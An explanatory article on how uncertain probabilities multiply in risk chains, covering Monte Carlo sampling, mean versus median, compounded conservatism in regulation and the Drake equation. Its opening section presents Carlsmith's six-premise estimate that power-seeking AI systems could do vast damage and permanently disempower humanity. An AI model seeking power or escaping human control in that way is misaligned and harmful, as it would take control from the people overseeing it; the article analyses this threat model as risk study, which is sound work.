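# Multiplying uncertain probabilities in catastrophe risk models

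## Probability chains and how they are simulated

A probability chain is a model that calculates the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Analysts use these chains when an outcome has happened too rarely, or never, to measure its frequency directly. For nuclear war, for example, an analyst can estimate how often crises arise, how often a crisis leads to shooting, and so on, then multiply the estimates. Each estimate is uncertain, often very uncertain, and multiplying them does not remove that uncertainty.

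Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published one such chain with all its numbers in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that by 2070 humanity loses control of power-seeking AI systems and suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His premises concern APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and model with reasonable accuracy how gaining power would affect those plans.

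| By 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
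| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do very great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

All six probabilities are Carlsmith's judgments rather than measurements. The 65% for the first premise is his forecast of AI progress, which draws on other Open Philanthropy work. He found the third premise hard to think about because he expected full alignment to be very difficult but was much less sure how difficult it would be to build a system that behaves acceptably in the circumstances it actually encounters. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about what six Hurricane Katrinas would cause, which is far less than the disempowerment of everyone. He admitted that he had not thought much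 about the sixth.

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the separate premises. The chain is an early example of the method in AI risk, but its inputs date from April 2021 and it is a poor guide to what he thinks now. A shorter version of the argument appeared in Oxford University Press' *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In autumn 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the future of the human species. He gave no end date or list of premises for that figure, so it is not directly comparable with the 5%.

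### The chain rule

The chain rule of probability is what licenses the multiplication. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B). Multiplying that by P(C given A and B) gives P(A and B and C), and the same step extends the chain to any number of events. The events need not be independent. One event may change the probability of another, which is called event dependence, but the rule still holds as long as each factor is the probability given all the earlier events.

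Because of that proviso, the 40% on the fifth premise applies only to a world in which APS systems exist, people have strong reasons to use them, alignment has turned out to be hard, and the damage has already passed a trillion dollars. Carlsmith's probability that AI disempowers humanity by this route is the running product, 5.4%.

The rule also doesn't determine how many premises to divide the argument into. In an appendix, Carlsmith offers a three-premise version: 65% that APS systems are feasible, 35% that aligned systems would then be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and 20% that deployed misaligned systems then disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, close to the result of the six-premise chain. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer chain because it doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems, and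 Carlsmith thinks that without such incentives misaligned systems would be less likely to look attractive to deploy. Worlds with strong incentives account for 32 of the 35 percentage points (80% × 40%). The other 3 points must come from the 20% of worlds without them, which implies a 15% probability of hard alignment in those worlds. The agreement between the two versions is only a weak check on the answer, because Carlsmith says that he tried to make his numbers consistent and had grown used to thinking in six premises.

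### Uncertainty about a probability

A probability can itself be uncertain, because the quantities used to calculate it may not be known exactly. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, a paper on probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear reactors, considers a motor-driven pump that has to run for 24 hours. If such pumps fail at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of a failure in that time is 1 − e^(−24λ). Even someone who knew λ exactly could not say whether a particular pump would fail, and λ is itself uncertain. The industry data that Deng uses give a mean of 5.8 failures per million hours, with a wide distribution around it.

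At the mean rate, the pump fails in about 1 in 7,200 runs. With Deng's parameters, the middle 90% of the distribution for that probability extends from about 1 in 1.8 million to about 1 in 1,900. Better records would narrow this range, but whether the pump fails in a particular run would still be a matter of chance. Deng uses the standard terms, calling this chance aleatory uncertainty and not knowing λ epistemic uncertainty.

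Carlsmith's fifth premise has no underlying failure rate, because the world will go through this at most once. Being unsure of one's own 40% must therefore mean something other than being unsure of such a rate. In a footnote on the definition of existential catastrophe, Carlsmith suggests a reading that also works well here. It sounds odd to have 50% credence that one's credence is above 90%, but much less odd to have 50% credence that it *would* be above 90% after six months' further thought. On this reading, the distribution is a forecast of what one's better-informed judgement would be. His own experience suggests that the forecast should be broad. He reports that his central estimate for the whole chain varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

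A single probability is enough for betting on one event, but it leaves out how far new evidence would move it. Suppose one coin is certainly fair and another has a wholly unknown bias, so that every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Both give even odds on the first toss. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1 in 2 for the fair coin, but has risen to 11 in 12 for the other.

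All of this is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose form we assume. Whether Carlsmith picked the right six premises is a question of structural uncertainty, which a distribution around the 40% does not account for.

### Running a simulation

Monte Carlo simulation draws each input at random from its distribution, computes the result, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of results. Carlsmith experimented with a rough version of this in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that accepts ranges in place of single numbers.

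The analyst first chooses a distribution for each factor, and this step involves most of the judgement. The simplest choice is a uniform distribution, in which all values between a minimum and a maximum are equally likely. It is easy to explain but has odd implications. For example, a uniform distribution from 20% to 60% treats 59% as just as likely as 40% but rules out 61%.

A beta distribution is usually a better fit for a probability, because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and can peak anywhere in that range. It has two parameters, α and β. The density at x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1), and the mean is α/(α+β). The ratio of α to β determines the best guess, and larger values at the same ratio express more confidence in it. With α = 4 and β = 6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.15. With α = 40 and β = 60, the mean is still 0.4, but the standard deviation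 drops to about 0.05.

Reactor analysts often use a lognormal distribution, the distribution of a positive quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed. It suits quantities that are known only to within a factor of three or ten. Analysts commonly describe its width by an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. Because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, it can produce values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. If a probability has a median of 0.4 and an error factor of 3, the 95th percentile is 1.2, and about one draw in twelve is above 1. Discarding those draws or setting them to 1 lowers the mean. The problem does not arise in practice for an accident frequency of one in a hundred thousand, because 1 is so far out in the tail that no simulation will reach it. A lognormal that works well for reactor accidents can therefore be a bad choice for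 a chain like Carlsmith's, whose smallest factor is 40%.

Next, the computer draws one value for each factor from its distribution and multiplies the values together. For Carlsmith's chain, the first draw might produce 0.58, 0.76, 0.31, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.93, which multiply to 2.8%. The second might produce 0.71, 0.83, 0.55, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.96, which multiply to 12.0%. The computer stores each product and repeats the process thousands of times. A later simulation of the same chain took its inputs from a survey instead of from Carlsmith.

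The stored products are the simulation's result. The mean is their average, and the median is the middle value when they are sorted from lowest to highest. With 10,000 sorted products, the 500th and the 9,500th mark off the middle 90%. The mean can be well above the median because a product of positive factors tends to have a long upper tail. For example, results of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 19% have a median of 3% and a mean of 6%.

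Carlsmith also ran a cruder test. He used his low-end estimate for every premise, then his high-end estimates, and got about 1% and about 40%. Sampling from distributions gave a narrower range because, if the computer draws the six factors independently, the chance that all of them land in their lowest tenth is one in a million. But independence is also an assumption, and Carlsmith warns that his sampling missed certain sorts of correlation. If whatever makes one premise likelier than he thought would also make the next one likelier, extreme results are much less rare.

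### How many draws

The mean of a simulation is itself a random quantity, and a second run will give a slightly different one. By the central limit theorem, the mean of n draws scatters around the true mean with a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual results. A 90% confidence interval is therefore 2 × 1.645 × s/√n wide. An analyst who wants that width to be no more than a fraction q of the mean m needs

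n ≥ 4 × 1.645² × s² / (q² × m²).

Deng calculates the number of draws needed for an interval whose full width is 2% of the mean, or 1% either way. A lognormal with an error factor of 10 needs about 170,000 draws. One with an error factor of 3 needs 16,500, even when the mean is ten times smaller, because only the ratio of s to m matters. Halving the interval always quadruples the number of draws needed. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, recommends 25,000 draws, which Deng calculates would estimate the mean of the distribution with an error factor of 10 to within 5%.

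Longer chains need more draws, because multiplying uncertain factors raises the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. For Deng's single pump, that ratio is 1.41. For three pumps that must all fail, with each pump's probability drawn separately, it is 5.10, and the same relative precision takes thirteen times as many draws.

Tails are even harder to estimate, because few draws land near the 95th percentile and only those help locate it. For the same 2% width, Deng finds that the 95th percentile needs 236,900 draws with the wide distribution and 54,232 with the narrow one. With the narrow distribution, that is over three times as many as the mean needed.

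If the results of a chain like Carlsmith's have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, about 1,100 draws will estimate the mean to within 5% of its value, or a quarter of a percentage point if the mean is 5%. Few people need a subjective estimate to be more precise than that. Ten million draws would remove almost all the sampling error but would not reduce the uncertainty in the six inputs.

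### A chain with two values per factor

A much cruder chain, also with six steps, is easier to reason about than Carlsmith's. The analyst believes that the probability of each step is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal likelihood, and treats these values as independent of one another. To simulate the chain, she tosses a fair coin for each step, writes down 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails, multiplies the six numbers, and repeats the process. She could instead list every product, because six coins can land in only 64 ways, all equally likely. She could also multiply once, using a single best guess for each factor, but the answer may look quite different.

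## What multiplying point estimates gets right and wrong

A point estimate is a single number used in place of an uncertain quantity, such as its mean, its median or a best guess. In the six-step chain where each factor is either 0.9 or 0.1, each has a mean of 0.5. Multiplying the six means gives 0.5^6, which is 1/64 or 1.56%. Averaging the 64 equally likely products gives the same answer.

### Multiplied means

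The two calculations agree because, for independent factors, the mean of a product equals the product of the means:

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y].

If X and Y are independent, the mean of X × Y is E[X] × E[Y]. When X has a particular value x, the mean of Y is still E[Y], so the mean of the product is x × E[Y]. Averaging that over all the values of X gives E[X] × E[Y]. The same argument extends to any number of independent factors, whatever the width or shape of their distributions. If Carlsmith's six percentages are the means of his beliefs about each premise, and his uncertainties about them are independent, then 5.1% is the right product even if he is very unsure of every one.

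The mean is also the right probability for a single event. The analyst of the two-value chain thinks there is a 1 in 64 chance that the event's probability is 53%, a 6 in 64 chance that it is 5.9%, and so on. By the law of total probability, her overall probability is the mean of these values, each weighted by its chance of being the true one.

Nichols and Zeckhauser defended the same rule for health regulation in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), using an example of two chemicals. Chemical A poses a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000. B's expected risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half of A's. A cautious person might choose A to rule out the higher risk, but that would double her chance of getting cancer. Risk aversion doesn't change the choice, because both chemicals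 have the same two possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer.

Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), was less sure that averaging is enough. He cited researchers who reject the idea that people should be indifferent between a known risk of 1 in 100,000 and an even chance of either twice that risk or none. He also argued that any summary number reflects a judgement about which errors are worse. Choosing the 95th percentile, for instance, treats an underestimate as nineteen times as bad as an overestimate. These may be good reasons for a regulator to use a number other than the mean, but they don't change a person's probability of getting cancer. The spread around the mean does matter when the same uncertain probability applies to repeated trials.

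### Mean and median in the two-value chain

Slides by Pilch (2014) from Sandia National Laboratories, *When the Safety and Security of the Free World are at Stake*, include the maxim that an estimate assuming average conditions "will almost always be wrong". This is true of the two-value chain in the sense that none of its 64 products equals the point estimate of 1.56%. The nearest are 0.66% and 5.9%.

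| Factors at 0.9 | Cases out of 64 | Product | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9% | 35% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.073% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.0081% | 0.1% |
| 0 or 1 | 7 | 0.0009% or less | under 0.01% |

The median product is 0.073%, less than a twentieth of the mean, and 57 of the 64 products are below the mean. The one case in which all six factors are 0.9 accounts for 53% of the mean. If the event happened, the probability of that case would rise from 1 in 64 to the same 53%, by Bayes' theorem.

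The mean, 1.56%, is the analyst's probability that the event will happen. The median, 0.073%, is the middle of the range of answers she might reach if she learned the true value of each factor. Most of those answers are far below the mean, which a report of the mean alone would hide. Reporting only the median would understate the chance of the event by a factor of 21.

The mean and median are also sensitive to different parts of the input. If the analyst lowers the bottom value of every factor from 0.1 to 0.01, the mean falls only from 1.56% to 0.89%, but the median falls by a factor of 1,000, to 0.00007%. Disagreement about how improbable a doubtful step might be therefore mostly affects the median. The mean depends much more on how high the factors could be.

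A short simulation can easily miss the case that matters most, in which all six factors are high. With 20 draws, there is a 73% chance of never drawing it. Runs that miss it give 0.74% on average, less than half the right answer.

### Why products are lopsided

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal, provided that a few of them don't dominate it. The product of many independent factors is therefore roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is roughly normal.

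The logarithm of a lognormal product is distributed symmetrically around its median, so the product is as likely to be over ten times its median as under a tenth of it. If the median is 1%, a value ten times as high is 9 percentage points above it, but a value a tenth as high is only 0.9 points below it. The mean is therefore higher than the median.

The gap between the mean and the median grows as the chain gets longer. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 0.9 and 0.1 is their geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and 0.3^6 is the median of 0.073%. Each extra step multiplies the mean by 0.5 but the typical product by only 0.3, so after ten steps the mean would be 165 times the median.

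The product of independent factors approaches a lognormal distribution as the number of factors grows, so the product of a short chain may not be close to lognormal. The product of two dice, for example, is lopsided, with a mean of 12.25 and a median of 10, but it can't exceed 36, and a lognormal has no upper limit. *The Limitations of Lognormal Distributions*, a conference abstract on estimating oil and gas resources, overstates the case when it describes the product of two independent variables as lognormal and gives two dice as an example.

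The difference matters because much of the mean comes from the upper tail. A lognormal matched to the two-value chain on the average and variance of the logarithm has the right median, but its mean is 2.7% instead of 1.56%. It gives some probability to products above 53%, which the chain can't produce.

### Medians and best guesses

If every factor is exactly lognormal, and the factors are independent, their product is exactly lognormal too. Let μ be the mean of the product's logarithm and σ² its variance. Both are sums of the corresponding figures for the factors. Then

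median = e^μ, mean = e^(μ + σ²/2), mode = e^(μ − σ²).

The mode is the value where the density is highest. The extra σ²/2 in the mean's exponent comes from averaging e^x over a normal distribution of x. Multiplying e^x by the normal density and completing the square gives e^(μ + σ²/2) times another normal density, centred on μ + σ². The area under that density is 1, so the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2).

Multiplying the medians of lognormal factors gives the median of their product, because the μ's add. But it understates the mean by a factor of exp(σ²/2). The mean is 2.7 times the median for one factor with an error factor of 10, and 19 times the median for a product of three such factors. Reactor analysts have used both the mean and the median of a lognormal as the point estimate. Le Duy, Vasseur and colleagues, from the French electricity company EDF and the University of Technology of Troyes,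 found that this practice could mislead decisions.

The rule for medians doesn't hold for every distribution. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Both medians are 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25. That is the mean of the product, but the product's median is about 0.19.

A "best guess" is even less reliable, because people often mean the mode by it. Finkel describes a lognormal with a median of 10 and what he calls a rather modest "factor of 25" uncertainty. Its mode is 0.75, its mean is 36.5 and its 95th percentile is 141. Multiplying the modes of three such factors gives 0.42, while the product's median is 1,000 and its mean is about 49,000.

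For probabilities above a half, the error often goes the other way, since there is more room below the best guess than above it. A beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 1.5 has a mode of 0.8 but a mean of 0.67. If six steps each have that distribution, multiplying the modes gives 26%, while multiplying the means gives 8.8%. So an analyst who multiplies people's best guesses can't tell from those guesses alone whether the product is too high or too low.

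### Compounded conservatism

Regulators often choose high values to avoid underestimating a danger. Bogen (1994) explains in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* that if they set each of several independent factors at, say, its 95th percentile and multiply them, the result is at a higher percentile of the product's own distribution.

Multiplying the 95th percentiles of five independent lognormal factors with equal spread gives about the 99.99th percentile of their product. On the logarithmic scale, each factor's 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above its median. With n factors, these distances add up to n × 1.645 times the standard deviation of one factor. But the standard deviation of the log of the product is only √n times that of one factor, because independent errors partly cancel. The result is therefore √n × 1.645 standard deviations above the product's median, which is 3.68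 for five factors.

How far the figure overshoots depends on how uncertain the factors are. If each of the five has an error factor of 3, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives 243 times the product's median. The product's true 95th percentile is about 12 times its median, so the multiplied figure is 21 times too high. The mean is 3 times the median. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a British guide, warns that combining conservative inputs can produce a "ridiculously unrealistic" output without the analyst knowing.

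Critics have sometimes exaggerated the effect. Finkel attacks the argument that multiplying five 95th percentiles leaves a chance of only 0.05^5, about 1 in 3 million, that the result is too low. That is the chance that all five values are too low at once, but the product can also be too low when one or two factors are far above their 95th percentiles and the others are below theirs. For three factors of equal spread, the product of the 95th percentiles is at about the 99.8th percentile, so the chance of an underestimate is about 1 in 500. For five such factors, it is about 1 in 8,500.

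Compounding is also weaker when one factor is much wider than the others. Suppose one factor has a logarithmic standard deviation of 1.5 and four others have 0.1. Setting all five at their 95th percentiles gives only about the 98th percentile of the product, because one factor contributes nearly all the uncertainty and the others vary too little to offset it. This fits the mixed results in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, in which Cullen (1994) tested five published simulations. She compared the cautious estimate with the value at the same percentile of the simulated results, and found the estimate's own percentile in those results. Conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases, but the effect was less notable in others.

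Much of the argument in the 1990s was about Superfund, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. *Superfund and Real Risks* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1994) describes how the agency calculates the cancer risk from benzene in groundwater. Assessors combine the benzene concentration with how much water people drink, how often and for how many years, then adjust for body weight. They multiply the resulting daily intake by the probability that a unit of benzene causes cancer. EPA guidelines called for conservative values for both the exposure factors and the probability of cancer.

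In *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993) wrote that the EPA wanted no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed to face a risk above its goal after a clean-up. They argued that its instructions to assessors compounded cautious assumptions, making risk estimates much more cautious than this target required.

Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured the effect at 141 sites by replacing the EPA's conservative values with mean values for only three inputs: contaminant concentration, length of exposure and ingestion rate. The conservative values gave risk estimates 27 times as high. Multiplying three factors, each set at three times its mean, would be enough to produce that difference. With mean values, clean-up would have become discretionary at over 40% of the sites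 that required it.

The exaggeration from compounding varies from one calculation to the next, so it can change the ranking of risks. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of two substances, one twice as dangerous as the other. If assessors overstate the greater risk by a factor of 2 and the lesser by a factor of 10, the safer substance looks two and a half times as dangerous as the other one.

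Even a cautious estimate can fall below the mean. Finkel considers three lognormal factors, each with a "factor of 100" uncertainty. The mean of their product is higher than its 95th percentile because a few very large values in the top 5% raise the average. A regulator who used that 95th percentile as a safe upper figure would understate the expected risk.

### NASA's comparison with simulated means

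Even the product of means can differ from the mean of a simulation. Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, examined when this happens in NASA's fault trees. A fault tree calculates the probability that a system fails from the probabilities that its parts fail. An AND gate represents a failure that requires all its inputs to fail, so it works like a probability chain. NASA gets its point estimate by setting every event's probability to its mean.

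When an AND gate has two independent events, each with a mean probability of 0.10, multiplying the point estimates gives 0.01, which is also the expected value. If the simulation uses the same draw for both events, the mean is 0.026. Point estimates also give the expected value for OR gates with independent events, where either failure is enough, because the probability is p + q − pq and the only product is of two independent quantities.

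Some disagreements between multiplied point estimates and simulations come from faults in the simulation. Collier and Reistle drew from a lognormal with a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5. Twenty draws gave an average of 0.1215, which is 21.5% too high, while 20,000 draws gave 0.0990. With a lognormal whose mean was 0.50, rejecting the draws above 1 lowered the mean to 0.33, and taking more draws won't correct that. They report rejecting 24% of the draws, but their parameters imply about 12%.

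The rule does not hold for division. Collier and Reistle divided one lognormal quantity by another, where the two were independent and both had a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5. The ratio of the means is 1, but the mean of the ratio is 2.60, because very small values of the denominator produce very large ratios. They note that fault trees rarely contain quotients. The problem could arise more often in a chain of probabilities if an analyst calculates a conditional probability by dividing one uncertain estimate by another.

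Their last condition is a long mission. Like Deng's pump, a part with failure rate λ fails during a mission of t hours with probability 1 − e^(−λt). For short missions this is almost exactly λt, so the mean rate gives the mean probability. For longer missions the curve flattens as it approaches 1, so a rate above the mean raises the probability by less than a rate equally far below the mean lowers it.

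Suppose the expected number of failures, λt, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5. Using the mean of 2 gives a failure probability of 86%. The two values themselves give 39% and 97%, which average 68%. Deng traces such gaps to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a curved function generally differs from the function of the average. When the curve bends downwards, as it does here, the point estimate is too high.

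## When the spread itself changes the answer

When the same unknown probability applies to many trials, its mean is no longer enough to calculate the chance of getting through all of them. That chance is the probability of getting through one trial raised to the power of the number of trials, and averaging before raising to a power gives a different result from averaging afterward.

### Repeated trials

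Suppose an event has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent for any given p. The chance that it never happens in N trials is (1 − p)^N. If p is uncertain, the overall chance of no event is the average of (1 − p)^N over the distribution of p, and

E[(1 − p)^N] ≥ (1 − E[p])^N.

This is Jensen's inequality again, but here the curve bends upwards, so ignoring the spread makes escape look less likely than it is. The spread has no effect for a single trial, but for two trials it raises the probability of escape by exactly the variance of p, since E[(1 − p)²] = (1 − E[p])² + Var(p).

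If a catastrophe has a known risk of 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 100 years is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Now suppose an analyst thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The mean is still 1%, and so is her probability of a catastrophe next year. But over the century the lower risk gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe and the higher one gives 85%, so her probability is their average, 47%.

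If catastrophes could recur, the expected number in the century would be one in both cases. With the uncertain risk, more of them would fall in the same centuries, and more centuries would have none.

Safe years are evidence about the risk, just as heads are evidence about the bias of the coin. After a century without a catastrophe, the analyst's probability that the annual risk is 0.1% rises from 50% to 86%, and her estimate of the risk for the following year falls from 1% to 0.35%.

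The gap grows with the number of trials. Over 10 years, the known risk gives a 9.6% chance of a catastrophe and the uncertain one 9.2%, a negligible difference. Over 1,000 years, the known risk makes a catastrophe almost certain, but the uncertain one gives only an 82% chance.

This depends on the same unknown risk applying every year. If the risk instead switched at random between 0.1% and 1.9% each year, every year would have a 99% chance of being safe regardless of what had happened before, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in the century would again be 63%.

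A long chain can have a much larger spread than this example. Suppose the two-value chain, with its six factors of 0.9 or 0.1, gives the probability that a machine fails, and a company runs 100 machines of the same design. Using the mean of 1.56% for each machine gives a 79% chance of at least one failure. Calculating that chance separately for each of the 64 possible values and then averaging gives 25%, because in most of the 64 cases the failure probability is so low that all 100 machines will probably work.

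### A galaxy of 100 billion trials

The best-known application of this idea is to extraterrestrial life. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch where everybody was. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so even a tiny chance of a civilisation at each one suggests there should be many, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. This is called the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes largely from multiplying point estimates.

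"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. With a point estimate of 0.1 for each factor, that probability is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the chance that the galaxy is empty is (1 − 10^−9)^(10^11), or about 3.7 × 10^−44.

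Next they let each factor take any value from 0 to 0.2 with equal likelihood. Each factor's mean is still 0.1, so the expected number of civilisations is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is now 21.45%. A few draws with high values keep the mean at 100, since the expected number can reach 51,200 if all nine factors are at their maximum. The median is only about nine, and in many draws several factors are near zero, which puts the expected number well below one.

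Scott Alexander (2018), in *SSC Journal Club*, simplified the argument to a single coin toss. If God made ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails, the mean would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. All the stars in this example depend on the same toss, just as all the stars in the toy model share the same nine unknown factors.

### The Drake equation with distributions

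Frank Drake, a radio astronomer, proposed the usual formula in 1961. It gives N, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at one time, as a product of seven factors:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

Drake's equation is an aid to thinking about the search for other civilisations. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) warns against treating it as a fundamental law or as something to solve. Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of the equation's factors, then made synthetic estimates by picking a value for each factor at random and multiplying them. The median expected number of civilisations was around a hundred, but about 30% of the results were below one.

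A collection of guesses may not show how uncertain people ought to be. Sandberg argues that the guesses are probably too optimistic and too narrow, because sceptics seldom publish estimates. He says better estimates would make an empty galaxy even less surprising. James Fodor, who later rebuilt the model with his own inputs, checked six of the lowest published values for the origin of life and of intelligence. He found that four did not match their sources and that none of the low values had a scientific basis. According to Sandberg, removing the most pessimistic estimates did not change the overall pattern.

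Sandberg and colleagues chose their own distributions for their main result. Most are log-uniform, so every power of ten in the range is equally likely.

| Factor | Meaning | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Fraction of those on which life starts | 1 − e^(−λVt), with λVt lognormal |
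| f_i | Fraction of those that develop intelligence | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Fraction of those that become detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

The formula for f_l has the same form as the one for Deng's pump. Here λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time, V is the volume of suitable material on a planet, and t is the time available, so λVt is the expected number of times life starts. The median of λVt is 1, with an enormous spread on either side.

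The simulated N has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. It is below one for the Galaxy in 52% of draws, and in 38% the expected number is below one even for the whole observable universe.

Because the factors are independent, the mean can be checked by multiplying their seven separate means, which gives about 28 million. Most of that comes from rare draws in which civilisations last for billions of years. Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, rebuilt the simulation and found more than 100 million civilisations in only 1.9% of draws. It also multiplied the medians of the factors and got 2,000, which is far above the median of the product because f_l is so lopsided. The median of f_l is 0.63, so draws can be only a little above it but can be far below it.

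A galaxy can contain civilisations even if the expected number is below one. If N is the expected number, the chance of no civilisations is about e^(−N), which is 37% when N is one. When N is uncertain, the probability of an empty galaxy is the average of e^(−N) over its distribution. Here it would be close to the 52% probability that N is below one, since the distribution covers so many powers of ten that few draws land near one. With a point estimate of 27 million for N, it would be e^(−27,000,000).

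### The origin of life

Uncertainty about the origin of life is nearly enough to produce the result on its own. When Sandberg and colleagues set all the other factors to their most favourable values, the probability of fewer than one expected civilisation was still 41% for the Galaxy and 32% for the observable universe.

We can reproduce the first of these figures by taking the most favourable values, 100 stars a year and a lifetime of 10 billion years, with every other factor at 1. The expected number is then 10^12 × f_l, which falls below one if f_l is below 10^−12. If the logarithm of λVt has a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, 10^−12 is 12/50, or 0.24, standard deviations below the median. A normal distribution has 41% of its probability below that point.

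Several people who rebuilt the model got lower numbers than the published ones. Lumina got 48% for the Galaxy and could not explain the discrepancy, even after going through the original code. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, also got 48% for the Galaxy, and 26% for the observable universe. The units of the spread would account for the difference, because a standard deviation of 50 can mean 50 powers of ten or 50 natural-log units, which is about 22 powers of ten.

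| Probability of fewer than one expected civilisation | Published | 50 powers of ten | 50 natural-log units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors uncertain, Galaxy | 52% | 52% | 48% |
| All factors uncertain, observable universe | 38% | 39% | 26% |
| Only origin of life uncertain, Galaxy | 41% | 41% | 29% |
| Only origin of life uncertain, observable universe | 32% | 32% | 15% |

The last column also fits Fodor's re-run, which gave 47%, 26%, 28% and 15%. More than halving the spread on the logarithmic scale lowers the answer by only four percentage points for the Galaxy as a whole, but it matters much more for the observable universe.

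Fodor objects that the paper never explains why the spread is so large. The paper argues partly from how long proteins would take to fold by chance, which he thinks is a poor guide because early life probably relied on catalysts that nobody has identified. He also asks why the paper uses a rate model only for the origin of life, when it could have used one for the evolution of intelligence too. Lumina also objects to the size of the spread. Even if the spread is measured in natural-log units, the middle half of the distribution for λVt extends from about 2 × 10^−15 to 4 × 10^14, which Lumina calls implausibly large. If it is measured in powers of ten, the range is about 10^−34 to 10^34.

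The best defence of the wide range is that nobody knows what chemical accident started life. If a long molecule had to assemble in the right order by chance, each extra unit could make the accident several times rarer, and a modest difference in the required length would change the rate by dozens of powers of ten. This is a good reason to allow for very low rates, but it is less help in deciding how much probability to give them.

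That second question matters more than the exact spread. Because the median of λVt is 1, the distribution of f_l has one peak near 0 and another near 1, with about half the probability in each, which makes it nearly the same as Alexander's coin. When life starts almost everywhere, the other factors in Lumina's version still give a 10% chance of fewer than one expected civilisation. So even an infinite spread could raise the total chance only to about 55%, which is half of 100% plus half of 10%.

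Moving the centre has a larger effect. Sandberg and colleagues also describe a version with separate log-uniform ranges for λ, V and t. The range for λ runs from 10^−188 to 10^15, and only about 16% of draws make life likely on a habitable planet. Lumina got 84% for the Galaxy with these inputs. The difference between 52% and 84% comes entirely from representing the same ignorance in two different ways.

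Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, offer some independent support for the two-peaked shape. They recall an argument by the physicist Edwin Jaynes about dissolving an unknown chemical in many beakers of water. The chemical will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none, because a result near half would require conditions in the room to be right at the tipping point. The same reasoning suggests that life starts on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any. But the argument weights the two extremes equally only because it assumes no other information, so it doesn't show that they are equally likely.

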